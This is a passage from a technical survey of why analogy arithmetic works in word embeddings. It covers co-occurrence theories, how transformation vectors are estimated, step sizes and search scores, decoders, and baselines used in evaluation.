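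In a second explanation, Alex Gittens and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a word's vector equals the sum of the vectors of the words that paraphrase it, as *man* and *royal* together might paraphrase *king*. According to Allen and Hospedales, the proof relies on three assumptions that fail in practice. It assumes that all words are equally common, that word2vec learns a conditional probability that its random pairs prevent it from learning, and that joint probabilities exist only for pairs of words.

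Allen and Hospedales keep the idea and drop these premises. For them, one set of words paraphrases another if the same words appear around both, counting only places where all members of a set occur together. The simplest case, which Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, works out, is that the PMI of a pair {a, b} with a context word is the PMI of a plus the PMI of b plus a correction for the dependence between a and b. Applied to an analogy, this becomes

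PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + paraphrase error + dependence errors

where PMI(queen) stands for the whole row of values. The paraphrase error is small if {queen, man} paraphrases {king, woman}. The dependence errors reflect how strongly the two words in each set attract or repel one another, and they come in offsetting pairs. To carry the result over to the embeddings, Allen and Hospedales also assume that the context vectors span the space, that compressing the rows roughly preserves sums, and that every small set of words has some chance of occurring together.

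Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. They found moderate support for the assumption about sums, because a linear compression of the PMI rows correlated with the word2vec vectors at 0.64 on average. But in a large set of analogies, only 16% of the word pairs that should paraphrase each other ever appeared together within a window of five words. Word2vec vectors trained with the same window still did as well on analogies as expected. Where Fournier and Dunbar could calculate the paraphrase error, they ranked the supposed paraphrase against all 100 million pairs of common words. Its average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the type of analogy.

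Allen and Hospedales had limited their claim in advance to corpora and windows large enough for the relevant words to occur together. Because text8 is small, the ranks are noisy, but the explanation still fails. The total error is PMI(queen) − PMI(king) + PMI(man) − PMI(woman), which involves only pairs of a target and a context word. The paraphrase error depends on the probabilities of three words occurring together, and these all cancel out in the sum. The equation is therefore always true, and a parallelogram can appear even if the paraphrase is poor. The total error must be small, which is the same as the ratio condition.

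Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose definition of a linear analogy gave the exact condition used earlier, start instead from the side lengths of the parallelogram. They add log P(x, y) to the PMI of two words and show that, in an exact factorization, the squared distance between the words decreases linearly as this sum rises. If two pairs have the same sum, the words in each pair are therefore the same distance apart. Allen and Hospedales reply that the sum has no clear motivation, and that equal sides do not make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. If one folds a paper parallelogram along a diagonal, its sides keep their lengths but are no longer parallel. The version of Ethayarajh and colleagues' paper published in 2019 also requires the four words to lie in a plane, which excludes the folded shape. Fournier and Dunbar consider it unlikely that real words meet this requirement, since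 the differences in real embeddings are only weakly parallel.

The differences within a relation are only weakly parallel. Arora and colleagues found that they had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with the relation's main direction and 0.035 with the next one. If the rest of each difference is unrelated from pair to pair, two differences have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. A good theory should therefore predict a shared direction with a lot of noise around it.

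### Words as bundles of binary attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition from a simple model of meaning. Every word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, each with the value +1 or −1, and every one of the 2ᵈ possible lists is a word. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values are equally common, two words that agree on attribute k co-occur 1 + sₖ times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree do so 1 − sₖ times as often. The strength sₖ lies between 0 and 1. If M(i, j) is the number of times by which the co-occurrence of words i and j exceeds chance, so that log M is PMI, then

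M(i, j) = the product over all k of (1 + sₖ) or (1 − sₖ)

For *king* and *queen*, which are both royal but differ in gender, M is (1 + s₁)(1 − s₂). Since *king* and *man* differ only in royalty, the ratio of their co-occurrences with any context word depends only on whether that word is royal. The same is true of *queen* and *woman*, so the ratio condition holds exactly.

To turn the matrix into embeddings with K dimensions, one takes the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A word's embedding consists of its entry in each of these K lists, multiplied by the square root of that list's eigenvalue. With strengths of 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender, M gives the following embeddings.

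| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The columns are ordered by eigenvalue, so an embedding with *n* dimensions uses the first *n* columns from the left. With two dimensions, *king* and *queen* have the same vector, so no arithmetic can tell them apart. With three, *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are both (0, 1.6, 0), and the analogy holds exactly. With four, the differences become (0, 1.6, 0, −0.8) and (0, 1.6, 0, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6, and the analogy fails because *king* − *man* + *woman* is closer to *king* than to *queen*.

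Accuracy therefore rises while new dimensions add attributes, and falls when they add products of attributes. Some products can enter the embedding before weaker attributes, since the eigenvalue of a product depends on the product of the strengths. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the first two, at 0.72, enters before the third attribute. With M, analogies that depend on weak attributes may then never work well at any embedding size.

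Taking the logarithm solves this problem by turning the product of factors into a sum. As a result, log M has no eigenvectors for products of attributes and at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Every analogy is exact once all the attributes are included. This explains why methods based on PMI do better than methods based on M.

With PMI, noise can still reduce accuracy. Korchinski and colleagues added random errors with standard deviation σ to log M. The eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to the number of words, 2ᵈ, but the largest eigenvalue of the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the attributes are easy to distinguish from the noise in a large vocabulary. Dimensions added after the last attribute, however, contain only noise, and analogies break down at around 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions, which is about 640 for 4,096 words and σ = 0.1.

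The same reasoning explains why the model does not need every combination of attributes to exist as a word. In simulations with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the words, which removes over 97% of the matrix, and added noise, yet analogies still worked very well. The reasoning also explains a puzzling 2020 finding by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues that *king* − *man* + *woman* still leads to *queen* after every sentence in which the paired words occur together is deleted. Deleting the pairs for one attribute changes only one entry in each row, and the many other royal or female words still carry the information.

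Korchinski and colleagues also tested real text, using Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 19,544 analogy questions, in 13 families, published by Mikolov's group. Analogies began to work at low dimensions, and the dimension at which they did so varied by family, as expected if the families' attributes differ in strength. Using the logarithm of M gave higher accuracy than using M throughout, and its accuracy leveled off at high dimensions. When they set the co-occurrences of the paired words to zero, accuracy hardly dropped. The eigenvalues for Wikipedia were also broadly spread, as they are in the model when strengths vary.

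This is good evidence that the model has the right overall structure, but it does not show that English words consist of independent binary attributes. Korchinski and colleagues point out that words with several meanings, such as *bank*, do not fit the model, and that some attributes form hierarchies. They extend the model to attributes with a neutral third value, so that *table* need not be male or female. The ratio condition follows directly from the independence of the attributes. The new result is that the parallelograms persist despite compression, noise and missing words.

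### How training builds up the differences

An eigenvector analysis describes the finished embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues worked out how they develop during training. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate when the vectors are short, and weighted the word pairs so that very common ones do not dominate. Training then amounts to fitting the bounded matrix described above by least squares, which they could solve exactly. If the vectors start out very small, the network learns the eigenvectors one after another, beginning with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes about (1/λ) log(λ/s²) units of time to learn, where s is its initial size in the embeddings. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as choosing fewer dimensions.

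In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, the first three eigenvectors corresponded to biography, government and geography. The differences for relations such as *going* to *went* were concentrated on a handful of the larger eigenvectors, many related to history or change over time, rather than on a single one. For each relation, they collected about 30 differences and compared the strength of the shared component with the typical strength of the rest. As the number of dimensions grew, this ratio rose, then fell because the later eigenvectors added more noise than signal. Relations with a higher peak ratio also had higher analogy accuracy.

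But accuracy did not always fall when the ratio did. With more dimensions, words also move farther apart, so *Tokyo* can remain the nearest word to *Japan* + (*Paris* − *France*) even as it gets farther from that point.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this type of analysis to networks that predict the next token, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) looks for exact solutions.

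### Attributes that form a circle or a line

Months do not fit the binary model because they are not made up of yes-or-no attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this property are sine and cosine waves, and the two largest waves place the months on a circle. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Both shapes appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

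So co-occurrence statistics can explain both why gender has a roughly constant transformation vector and why steps around the calendar do not have one. The circle of months is as robust as the parallelograms. It remained after Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months, because words like *ski* and *beach* still indicate the season.

### Encoders that do not learn from co-occurrence

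All of these theories need a table of how often discrete items appear together. An autoencoder for images or puzzle grids has no such table, and nothing in its training compares the contexts of two items, so there are no ratios that could match. The theories therefore don't predict whether its differences will be parallel. An argument that they will be needs another basis, such as the cancellation that occurs when an encoder adds up separate contributions from an item's parts.

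The explanation for text partly extends to some image encoders. Contrastive training, like word2vec, pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of random pairs apart, and Karkada and colleagues show that a matrix factorization can approximate such a loss too. They demonstrate this for SimCLR, where each matching pair is two altered copies of the same picture and the matrix records which pictures are likely to be copies of one another. Whether the matrix contains equal ratios for a rule such as "rotate the car" depends on how the copies were made. Solving the training process exactly is also harder for pictures, because they share pixels, whereas each word in a vocabulary has its own entry.

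## Estimating the vector, applying it and reading out an answer

Anyone who uses the method has to choose example pairs, decide how far to move the query, and turn the computed vector into an answer. Each choice can change the result even if the encoder stays the same. Suppose that a network has encoded three example pairs of one rule as points in a plane:

| Input | Output | Output − input |
|---|---|---|
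| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 2) | (2.2, 2.8) | (2.2, 0.8) |
| (2, 1) | (3.8, 2.2) | (1.8, 1.2) |

The mean of the three differences is (2, 1). If the query is at (1, 3), adding the mean gives (3, 4).

### One example pair or several

Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and d̄ the mean of the K differences. For any vector u,

Σ‖dᵢ − u‖² = Σ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + K‖d̄ − u‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on u, and the second is zero only if u = d̄. The mean difference is therefore the least-squares estimate of a shared translation. For the three pairs, the sum of squared errors is 0.16 with the mean difference, (2, 1), and 0.40 with the second pair's difference, (2.2, 0.8).

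Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove the same result for a whole distribution of pairs. They study activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's hidden states to change its behavior. Their examples are responses that do or do not show a behavior, such as refusing a request. On multiple-choice tests of seven behaviors, the mean difference gave higher accuracy than three other ways of computing the vector. For refusal it reached 90%, against 64% for the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which they vary most. That direction can be far from the one they share. For example, the three differences above vary only along (1, −1), which is 72 degrees away from (2, 1).

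The mean difference also equals the mean output minus the mean input, here (3, 2) − (1, 1). One can therefore compute it from two unmatched groups, such as photos of smiling people and photos of other people who aren't smiling. Matched pairs usually give a more precise estimate, because whatever the input and output share cancels within each pair. They also show how much the difference varies from pair to pair.

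To see what averaging gains, write each difference as dᵢ = v + eᵢ, where v is the shared translation and eᵢ the pair's own deviation from it. If the deviations are independent, with mean zero and an expected squared length of σ², then

E‖d̄ − v‖² = σ²/K

The three pairs give an estimate of 0.08 for σ², so their mean is typically off by about √(0.08/3) = 0.16, and a single pair by 0.28. But the query has its own deviation, which averaging over other pairs can't remove. With K pairs, the expected squared error of the computed vector is σ²(1 + 1/K). This is 2σ² with one pair, 1.33σ² with three and 1.02σ² with 50, and it approaches σ², half the one-pair error, as K grows.

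This matters a great deal for word vectors like those of Arora and colleagues, in which a single difference is typically about 59 degrees from its relation's main direction. If the deviations are unrelated and the differences equally long, the mean of ten differences is about 28 degrees from the main direction, and the mean of 50 is about 13 degrees from it. But the correct step for a new query is still about 59 degrees from the main direction. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* that accuracy on Russian noun endings stopped improving at about 50 pairs, which fits this pattern.

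The formula underestimates the error if the deviations are positively correlated, as they can be when the pairs share a peculiarity. If the correlation between any two deviations is ρ, the squared error of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). This never falls below ρσ², so when ρ is close to 1, averaging fifty pairs can be little more accurate than using one.

### When averaging cancels the signal

If half the differences are (2, 1) and half are (−2, −1), their mean is zero and the method returns the query unchanged. This can happen when a relation is symmetric and the examples list it in both directions, or when one label covers several rules, such as moving an object left in some pictures and right in others.

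A simple check of whether the differences agree is their mean pairwise cosine similarity, which is 0.99 for the three pairs above. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 500 differences per behavior, combining five pairs of prompts with 100 questions. For some behaviors, the differences agreed within each question but rotated from one question to the next, so the overall mean matched individual questions poorly. The best steering result they could find tended to be worse for behaviors with stronger rotation (a correlation of −0.46).

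A mean vector can also work on average while failing for many individual queries. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from every type of prompt moved the average response in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way. The mean cosine similarity of the differences predicted which datasets would have this problem.

A mean that gets shorter as pairs are added is less worrying, because noise adds length and averaging over more pairs reduces the noise. The expected squared length of d̄ is ‖v‖² + σ²/K, so its length should shrink toward that of v as K grows. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern for language models, where vectors estimated from more examples were shorter and steered better. Cancellation is a problem only if the length falls to near zero.

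If the right step varies across the latent space, one can use the difference from the example whose input is nearest to the query. The nearest input to (1, 3) is (0, 2), whose difference of (2.2, 0.8) gives (3.2, 3.8) instead of (3, 4). This loses the noise reduction from averaging, so it helps only if nearby items have similar differences, and here they may not. The three differences fit a pattern in which moving one unit to the right changes the step by (−0.2, 0.2) and moving up changes nothing. By that pattern, the correct step for the query is (2, 1), and the nearest example is misleading. Three pairs are too few to tell such a pattern from chance.

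Averaging over several neighbors is a compromise between using the average vector and using the nearest example's vector. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) does this for photos by subtracting the mean of similar images without an attribute from the mean of similar images with it. Researchers have also compared average and nearest-example vectors on grid puzzles.

### Confounded examples

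Averaging the differences keeps everything they share, even what isn't part of the rule. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a smile vector from CelebA, a set of labeled celebrity photos, by subtracting the mean vector of unsmiling faces from the mean vector of smiling ones. Using this vector to remove a smile also made faces look more male.

The cause was the makeup of the sample:

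| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% |

Men are 35% of the smiling faces (17/48) but 48% of the unsmiling ones (25/52). Suppose that the encoder adds a vector s for a smile and a vector m for being male. The difference of the two means is then

s + (0.35 − 0.48) m = s − 0.13 m

Subtracting this vector removes the smile but also adds 13% of the step from female to male. The overlap is larger for open mouths, which appear in 75% of the smiling faces and 23% of the others. By the same calculation, an uncorrected smile vector includes about half of the step that opens a mouth.

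White corrected this by copying images from the rarer combinations until the sample was balanced. This is equivalent to averaging one smile vector computed from men and one from women, so that sex cancels within each group. With balanced samples, White could also control smiling and mouth opening separately. But copying adds no new information, so if a sample contains only ten unsmiling women, the balanced vector depends heavily on those ten.

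Suppose that in the plane the first coordinate measures smiling, the second measures femininity, and the rule should only add a smile. The second entry of the mean difference (2, 1) should then be 0, and more pairs of the same kind would only estimate the wrong vector more precisely. A balanced sample would give a vector close to (2, 0) and move the query to about (3, 3).

Balancing m yes-or-no attributes requires examples of all 2ᵐ combinations, or 1,024 for ten attributes. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) proposes generating new images to fill the rare combinations. Balancing an attribute also requires labels for it. As *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) points out, the resulting vector isolates the attribute of interest only if the unobserved attributes are unrelated to it.

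White ran into this problem with blur. A vector based on CelebA's labels removed blur but also brightened the pictures, apparently because people were more likely to label dark images as blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so White couldn't use one to balance the sample. White instead blurred a set of photos with a filter, encoded both versions, and took the difference between the means. The two groups differed only in blur because they contained the same photos, and the new vector sharpened images without brightening them. When software can apply the rule to example inputs, making pairs this way is safer than balancing labels.

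### The step size

The computed vector can be f(c) + αv, where the step size α sets how far to move. A step size of 1 completes the parallelogram. If v is a noisy estimate, however, a smaller step has a lower expected squared error. Under the assumptions used for averaging, the best step size for a mean of K differences is

α = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + σ²/K)

where v is the true shared translation. For differences like those of Arora and colleagues, this is about 0.26 with one pair and 0.95 with 50. The three pairs in the plane are so consistent that the best value is 0.99. The result fits another finding in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, that vectors from few examples worked best with small steps and vectors from many examples tolerated larger ones.

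Activation steering usually has no single correct output, so researchers look for a step size α that produces the desired behavior without damaging the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed this trade-off in a simplified model and tested the predictions on eleven language models. For small α, the loss in general prediction quality grows with α². Most words related to the behavior become more likely up to some step size and less likely after it. At very large step sizes, the output no longer depends on the prompt, because the model rescales its hidden states, leaving little besides the added vector.

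A search by cosine similarity has the same problem, since the direction of f(c) + αv approaches that of v for every query as α grows. Smaller changes in α can also change the answer. If the candidates are (3.2, 3.8) and (6, 8), the closest in direction is (6, 8) for α = 1 but (3.2, 3.8) for α = 2.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest step at which the output does not yet degenerate, then choosing the best step below it that keeps quality above a set level. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a similar search, which tries whole numbers from 1 to 5, then searches around the best one in increments of 0.1, rejecting any setting whose coherence score falls below 75. Picking the best α on the test questions inflates the result, so this choice should be made on separate data. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) splits its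 questions in half for this reason.

Step sizes also don't carry over between networks whose vectors have different lengths. The same study tried values up to 5,000 for a Gemma model but only up to 500 for a Qwen model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead expresses the step as a fraction of the length of the vector it changes. For example, the step from the query (1, 3) to (3, 4) has a length of 2.24, which is 71% of the query's length of 3.16. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adjusts the step to the query, reducing it for prompts unlike the example data and switching it off for the most unusual ones.

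### Finding the answer by search

If the possible answers are known, one can encode them all and pick the one whose vector is closest to the computed vector. The result can depend on how closeness is measured. If the computed vector is (3, 4) and the candidates are (3.2, 3.8) and (6, 8), the first is closer by Euclidean distance (0.28 versus 5), but the second has the higher cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as (3, 4).

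Which measure is better depends on what length means in the latent space. In the model of Arora and colleagues, more common words have longer vectors, which is a reason to ignore length for words. If length reflects a property that must be right in the answer, such as the size of an object, distance is better. If all candidates have length 1, the two measures rank them the same way.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, compared three ways to score a candidate word w for the analogy "a is to b as c is to what". They named the usual one 3CosAdd. Writing a, b, c and w for the words' vectors, it is

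3CosAdd: cos(w, c + b − a)

If all vectors have length 1, the numerator of this cosine is w · c + w · b − w · a, and the denominator is the same for every candidate. The ranking is therefore the same as for

cos(w, c) + cos(w, b) − cos(w, a)

So 3CosAdd looks for a word that is similar to *woman* (c) and *king* (b) but not to *man* (a). If the vectors have different lengths, each cosine is weighted by the length of the corresponding vector a, b or c.

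In a sum, one large term can outweigh the others. When Levy and Goldberg asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what", word2vec vectors gave Mosul a score of 0.748 and Iraq 0.655. Iraq was more similar to England, but only by 0.153 to 0.130, whereas Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad, by 0.755 to 0.631. They therefore proposed multiplying the similarities:

3CosMul: cos(w, c) cos(w, b) / (cos(w, a) + ε)

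where ε = 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying is like adding logarithms, so relative differences matter instead of absolute ones. Iraq now wins by 0.736 to 0.691.

The third score, PairDirection, compares the two differences directly:

PairDirection: cos(w − c, b − a)

This score ignores how far w is from c. In the plane, a candidate at (21, 13), in the correct direction from c but at ten times the correct distance, would get a perfect score of 1. The table gives all of these scores for the two original candidates, with a = (1, 0), b = (3, 1) and c = (1, 3).

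| Score | (3.2, 3.8) | (6, 8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to (3, 4) | 0.28 | 5.00 | (3.2, 3.8) |
| 3CosAdd, original lengths | 0.998 | 1.000 | (6, 8) |
| Sum of three cosines | 1.14 | 1.17 | (6, 8) |
| 3CosMul | 1.23 | 1.30 | (6, 8) |
| PairDirection | 0.99 | 0.95 | (3.2, 3.8) |

Levy and Goldberg tested the scores on word2vec vectors and on the rows of a PMI matrix with negative values set to zero, both computed from Wikipedia. They used 8,000 grammar questions and the mixed set from Mikolov's group, which includes many geography questions. They excluded the three input words from the search, as is usual.

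| Score | word2vec, grammar | word2vec, mixed | PMI rows, grammar | PMI rows, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | 54.0% | 62.7% | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| 3CosMul | 59.1% | 66.7% | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| PairDirection | 9.3% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

PairDirection does badly because many of the 189,533 words in the vocabulary lie in roughly the right direction from the query but are barely related to it. It did best at ranking given word pairs by how well they fit a relation (44.8%, against 38.5% for 3CosAdd with word2vec), since the words in those pairs were already related.

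Multiplication helped much more with the PMI rows than with word2vec, probably because Levy and Goldberg rescaled the word2vec cosines first. They replaced each cosine x with (x + 1)/2 because cosines between word2vec vectors can be negative. With this change, Mosul again scores higher than Iraq, by about 0.87 to 0.83. The change makes 3CosMul behave much like 3CosAdd, because the logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small.

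Later tests found little advantage for 3CosMul. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured an average gain of 3 percentage points with word2vec. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, found that 3CosMul beat 3CosAdd in only six of 13 embedding models.

Searches also tend to return the same wrong answer to different questions. In Levy and Goldberg's test with word2vec, Fresno was the wrong answer to 82 questions about which state a city is in. Wrong answers that appeared at least ten times for the same relation made up 39% of all errors. This is easy to detect by counting how often each answer occurs.

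### Learning from many word pairs

3CosAdd uses a single example pair, so it picks up whatever is peculiar to those two words, such as the other meanings of *queen*. Drozd and colleagues tested two methods that use many pairs. The first, 3CosAvg, replaces b − a by the mean difference:

3CosAvg: cos(w, c + d̄)

The second, LRCos, does not use a transformation vector. It trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to recognize the kind of word that the answer should be, such as a capital city. The outputs of the example pairs serve as positive examples, and the inputs and some random words as negative ones. The score is

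LRCos: P(w belongs to the target class) × cos(w, c)

To find the capital of France, it looks for a word that is probably a capital and is similar to *France*.

Drozd and colleagues used BATS, a test set with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. They held out two pairs at a time and learned from the other 48. With word2vec vectors, the accuracies were:

| Type of relation | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
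|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (*Athens*, *Greece*) | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Word meaning (*sofa*, *couch*) | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Inflection (*student*, *students*) | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Word formation (*bake*, *baker*) | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |

Mahajan and colleagues compared the methods on 13 models. The averaging method, 3CosAvg, beat 3CosAdd in all of them, and LRCos beat 3CosAvg in eight. LRCos helps most when the answers form a clear class, such as words ending in *-er*, and less with synonyms, which can be any kind of word. Its errors are more often words with the right form but the wrong meaning, such as *realizes* where the answer is *happens*.

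The success of LRCos shows that word vectors contain information about a relation that 3CosAdd doesn't use. LRCos never computes the differences between vectors, so its success isn't evidence that those differences are parallel. Some researchers still add and subtract vectors, but first project them onto a subspace relevant to the relation.

### Reading out with a decoder

A decoder needs no list of candidates and can produce items that nobody has encoded before. But it returns an output for every vector, including vectors unlike any it was trained on.

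Generative networks often learn to decode vectors drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior, in which every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, point out that arithmetic on these vectors produces vectors with a different distribution. If a, b and c are independent draws, each entry of c + b − a has variance 3, so the result is typically √3 times too long. In 100 dimensions, nearly all vectors from the prior have a length close to 10, while the computed vector's length is about 17. If the prior is a normal distribution, dividing the result by √3 gives it the same distribution as the prior.

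This calculation may help explain a result that Radford and colleagues found with generated faces. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) reports that using one vector for each of the three terms worked poorly, but averaging three vectors for each worked well. An average of three independent draws has variance 1/3, and adding or subtracting three such averages brings the variance back to 1. Averaging would therefore have corrected the length of the resulting vector as well as reducing the noise.

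Dividing by √3 overcorrects if a and b are a true example pair, because an input and its output usually have similar vectors. If their entries have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of c + b − a is only 1.2, and the result is about 10% too long. Dividing also shrinks the query's contribution, which can change features that should stay the same under the rule.

The harm done by the wrong length is less clear. Agustsson and colleagues measured image quality for points halfway between two vectors, which are too short rather than too long. On four image collections, a standard quality score fell by 4% to 17%, and correcting the distribution restored it. They did not measure the effect on analogies. For faces, the difference was hard to see even where the score fell most, so a decoder can tolerate some mismatch.

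A vector of the right length can still decode to a poor output. White notes that a latent space can contain dead zones, regions that are plausible under the prior but where the network places no real items. If an encoder is available, one can measure the distance from the computed vector to the nearest encoded real item and compare it with typical distances between real items. If the computed vector is much farther away, the decoder is extrapolating, and a poor picture may come from the decoder even if the transformation vector is right.

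## Testing whether the vector did the work

If the right answer is already the query's nearest neighbor, as Beijing may be for China, adding almost any small vector to the query will appear to solve the analogy.

To see how small, let all word vectors have length 1, and compare the right answer d with a wrong candidate w. Writing v for the transformation vector, the search prefers d if (c + v) · d is greater than (c + v) · w, which is the same as

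c · d − c · w > v · (w − d)

The left side is how much more similar d is to the query than w is. The right side cannot exceed the length of v times the distance between w and d. Suppose that c · d is 0.7 and that c · w and w · d are both 0.5. The left side is then 0.2 and the distance is 1, so every vector shorter than 0.2 ranks d above w, whatever its direction. Most longer vectors do too. In 300 dimensions, a vector of length 1 in a random direction typically changes this comparison by only about 0.06.

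### Baselines that ignore the example pair

Linzen measured how much of the method's accuracy comes from such head starts. The test used three sets of word2vec vectors trained on the same text (a web corpus and Wikipedia), with context windows of two, five or ten words on either side. The questions, published by Mikolov's group, cover 14 relations such as plurals and capitals. Linzen compared 3CosAdd, the usual search by cosine similarity, with searches that leave out part of the example pair. All searches in the table exclude the three input words, and the baseline figures follow from the margins Linzen reports.

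| Window | 3CosAdd (nearest to c + b − a) | Nearest to c + b | Nearest to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The vectors with the shortest window had the lowest accuracy but beat the baselines by the largest margin, so they give the best evidence of consistent differences.

The margin also varied greatly between relations. With the five-word window, the query's nearest neighbor was the right answer to 70% of plural questions. Subtracting the transformation vector instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. The baselines did poorly on superlatives (*bad*, *worst*), so high accuracy there is stronger evidence that the vector helped.

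Linzen also asked every question backwards. This flips both differences but leaves the angle between them unchanged, so accuracy should stay the same if it depends only on that angle. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It was 69% from US cities to their states but 17% from states to cities, where a drop is expected because each state has many cities. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has one capital. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated with the changes in the query-only baseline (0.72), which suggests that much of the drop came from how many other words lie close to the answers.

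Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that accuracy also depended on closeness in BATS, the test set with 40 relations. With GloVe vectors, 3CosAdd answered 1.3% of questions correctly when the cosine similarity between query and answer was below 0.1, 17% when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 86% when it was between 0.8 and 0.9. LRCos, which uses no transformation vector, showed the same trend.

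This correlation does not prove that the vector contributed nothing. Two words that differ only in the relation of interest should be similar in every other way, so their vectors can be close together and still differ cleanly by that relation. In one illustration, Rogers and colleagues used ten verb pairs to look for *remarry* from *marry*, and the choice of pair clearly affected the answer. Only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. The other nine pairs led to other words related to *marry* (*fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*).

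More recent networks need the same check. Mahajan and colleagues included a baseline that returns the nearest neighbor of one of the input words. On inflections, this baseline beat 3CosAdd with vectors from the language models LLaMA3 (10.0% to 7.9%), Mistral and OLMo. With OpenAI's ada embeddings, 3CosAdd beat the baseline, 76.1% to 27.6%.

Systems that answer analogies without vector arithmetic can also use this shortcut. Petersen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Claire Stevenson and colleagues in which language models such as GPT-3 solved analogies about as well as 11-year-olds. Some of the models' answers may have come from associations with the third term alone.

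### Why the search returns the query

When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the search returned the query in 93% of cases and the example output in another 5%. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that allowing the input words cut accuracy on the same questions from 72% to 19% with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS fell from 26% to 6%.

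Fournier and colleagues explain this by splitting the score into three parts. Write u for the true difference, d − c. Since d = c + u, the dot product of the computed vector with the answer is

(c + v) · d = c · d + v · u + v · c

The first term is the within-pair similarity, which measures how close the answer is to the query. The second is the offset similarity, which is large if the two differences are long and parallel. The third does not depend on the answer, so it cannot affect the ranking. Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the questions for each BATS relation, using word2vec vectors. The offset similarity was always positive but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

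For the answer to beat the query itself, (c + v) · d has to exceed (c + v) · c. If the word vectors have length 1, this happens when

v · u > 1 − c · d

The right side equals half the squared length of u, so if v and u are equally long, the condition holds only when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. For BATS inflections, the average cosine similarity between differences is 0.295, which corresponds to about 73 degrees, so the search will normally return the query. Excluding the query removes this requirement, and the answer only has to score higher than the other words in the vocabulary.

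Schluter, like Rogers and colleagues, had suggested another cause, that the example input and output are so close together that their difference is almost zero. Fournier and colleagues reject this because the differences for a relation have similar lengths, so if u is long enough to lead from the query to the answer, v is too. In their data, the differences were about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding v moves the query a long way, but mostly in directions that do not bring it closer to any word.

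### Clusters and matched pairs

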